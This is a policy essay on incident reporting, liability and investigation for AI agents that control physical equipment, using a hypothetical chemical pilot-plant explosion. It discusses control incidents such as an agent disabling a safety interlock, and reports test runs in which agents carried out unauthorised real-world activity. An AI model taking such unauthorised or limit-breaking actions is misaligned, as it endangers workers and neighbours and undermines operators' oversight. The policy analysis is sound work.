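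The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the action counts as instructed. A footnote gives the example of an agent manipulating physical actuators, such as valves or motors, without authorisation.

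The pilot plant's explosion still would not clearly fit the definition. The company had told the agent to raise the yield, and the operator approved the new temperature. Although the definition includes implicit policies, that approval makes it hard to argue that the agent broke an unstated policy of staying within the tested range. An agent that disabled the interlock to reach 165 °C would clearly fit.

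The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. TechRadar objects that the victims of recent incidents were not training or evaluating such agents. These victims are not the intended readers, but the practices do ask developers to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. According to the same article, courts and others will probably treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give them some legal weight.

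NIST may produce guidance closer to what the pilot plant needs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering guidance on malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and has put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. No statute appears to back the task force's disclosure demand.

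### Proposals for stronger duties

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Rules would specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify which agent did what. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Governments would test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, with checks that the fixes were made, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

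A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose that a month before the accident, the same agent had proposed an untested temperature at another company's plant, and an engineer there had refused and asked for a sealed test, which showed a violent decomposition. No current AI law would require anyone to report this, and the pilot plant's owner would probably never hear of it. GovAI's near-miss recommendation might help if it covered mistakes by deployed agents and the developer learned of the refusal.

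The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. It found that no harm resulted, and by October it had described additional layers of network isolation and monitoring. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards for the tests, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

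Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a federal body with subpoena power but no regulatory role. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov. It would investigate cybersecurity incidents, so it could examine an agent that broke into a plant's controls, but probably not an agent that the plant's owner had connected to them.

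The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Both bills were still before Congress in September 2026.

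### The case against new bodies and duties

Duplication is a serious concern for developers, who from January 2027 could have to report a single incident on different timetables in New York, California and the EU. Illinois will also require audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving one agency priority over the others. For the pilot plant, a new board would duplicate the CSB, which can already investigate chemical explosions. Hiring CSB staff who understand AI models and requiring developers to preserve records would probably help more.

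The case for keeping reports secret is stronger for computer breaches than for explosions. A detailed report on a breach can show attackers how to repeat it, whereas a report that a mixture decomposes at 150 °C mainly helps other people avoid the danger. Both California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish annual summaries from January 2027, but without names, so a plant owner could not learn from them whether its own agent had caused trouble elsewhere. Eurasia Review suggests a confidential technical report alongside a public summary, which would work if the summary identified the product and the conditions.

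The same article notes that protected logs and independent evaluations are expensive, and that a standard only the largest companies can meet would leave smaller developers less able to find and share dangerous failures. Shared templates and facilities could reduce these costs. The cost of keeping logs also depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent makes a decision every 30 seconds and each one takes 100 kilobytes to record, including the agent's inputs. A year of non-stop operation would produce about 105 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

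Another objection is that requiring companies to be candid can make them less so, because, as Hoefer points out, a report that sets out what failed and what engineers knew is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Legal protection for companies that report would encourage openness, but if it covered the facts, a company could report an accident to keep them from the people it had injured. The American rule for the CSB and NTSB is a better model, because it excludes the boards' conclusions from lawsuits but leaves the underlying records available.

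### What a developer can settle before an accident

A developer can take the steps below without waiting for Congress. Some are already required by law in certain places, and others are only common practice or proposals.

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Divide duties with the deployer in writing | Practice |
| State the tested limits of use | Practice; law in the EU for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
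| Keep records | Practice; law in the United States once a lawsuit is likely, and in the EU for high-risk systems from the same dates |
| Carry insurance | Practice; compulsory cover for AI is a proposal |
| Notify the government | Law for incidents that meet a threshold; otherwise voluntary |
| Notify those affected | Practice, under the October guidance |
| Admit outside investigators | Practice, by invitation; compulsory investigation by an AI body is a proposal |
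| Pay before fault is decided | Law for some employers and airlines; a proposal for AI developers |

The most useful clause in the pilot plant's contract would specify who sets the temperature limits. It could require the owner to enter a tested range before the agent starts, and require the developer to make the agent stop and request a test before going outside that range. It should also name the people who may raise a limit or shut the agent down. A clause that only makes the customer responsible for everything the agent does would shift the cost without preventing the accident, and the injured worker would still have their own legal claims.

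The developer should also say what it has tested. A description such as "suitable for chemical reactors" is too vague to help an operator much. If the developer said that the agent has run only on simulated reactors and cannot predict decompositions missing from its data, the operator would have a reason to refuse to run the reactor at 155 °C. The developer should repeat its tests when it replaces the underlying model, because the new version may explore differently.

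Thirty days is too short a time to keep the records of an agent that controls dangerous equipment. The Monaca investigation lasted far longer than that, and an injured person in England normally has three years to sue. The EU's future six-month minimum for high-risk systems is better but still shorter than either. The October practices also call for preserving model weights and rejected actions as far as an investigation needs them, according to National Law Review. At a plant, rejected actions could show that the agent had repeatedly tried to exceed a limit. Companies need to work out before an accident how to keep these records while following privacy rules, which may require them to delete personal data.

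Both companies should read their insurance policies closely. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI, which includes language models. A plant owner with ample cover for explosions could still face a dispute over one that began with a language model's command.

### What a developer should do afterwards

The developer's first job is to prevent a second explosion. If other plants use the same agent, the developer should tell them that day, before the cause is known, to keep their reactors within tested limits. It should also save an unaltered copy of the agent before changing anything. Under the EU's high-risk rules, providers will have to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation. In the United States, fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to delay a repair, because federal courts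 do not accept a later repair as evidence of negligence or a defect.

The developer should then tell the plant's owner and the relevant authorities what it knows and what it has preserved, without waiting to be certain. A brief early notice, such as "Our agent was connected to this reactor, and we have its inputs from 6 a.m. onwards", would help the US Chemical Safety Board more than a polished report three months later.

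If the CSB does not take the case, the developer can invite outside investigators, preferably under terms agreed before any accident. The investigators should choose which records to examine and whom to interview, and publish their findings without the developer's approval, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and personal data. This may conflict with legal advice, since National Law Review recommends that companies run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve the legal protections that can keep documents out of court. A review run that way may help the company, but it cannot replace an independent one whose findings the injured and other plant owners can read.

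Injured people also need money long before investigators finish. In most American states, employers' insurance pays an injured employee without proof of fault, but in exchange the employee usually cannot sue the employer. Neighbours of the plant have no such cover. After a passenger is killed or injured, European airlines must make an advance payment for immediate needs within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to compensation. For a death, the minimum is a little over $20,000. The payment is not an admission of liability, and the airline can deduct it from any later award.

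An AI developer could make a similar promise in its contracts, covering medical bills and lost wages for anyone hurt by equipment its agent controls. If the plant's owner turned out to be at fault, the developer could recover the money from the owner. The developer would sometimes pay for an accident that was nobody's fault, as in the version where the sealed test finds nothing.
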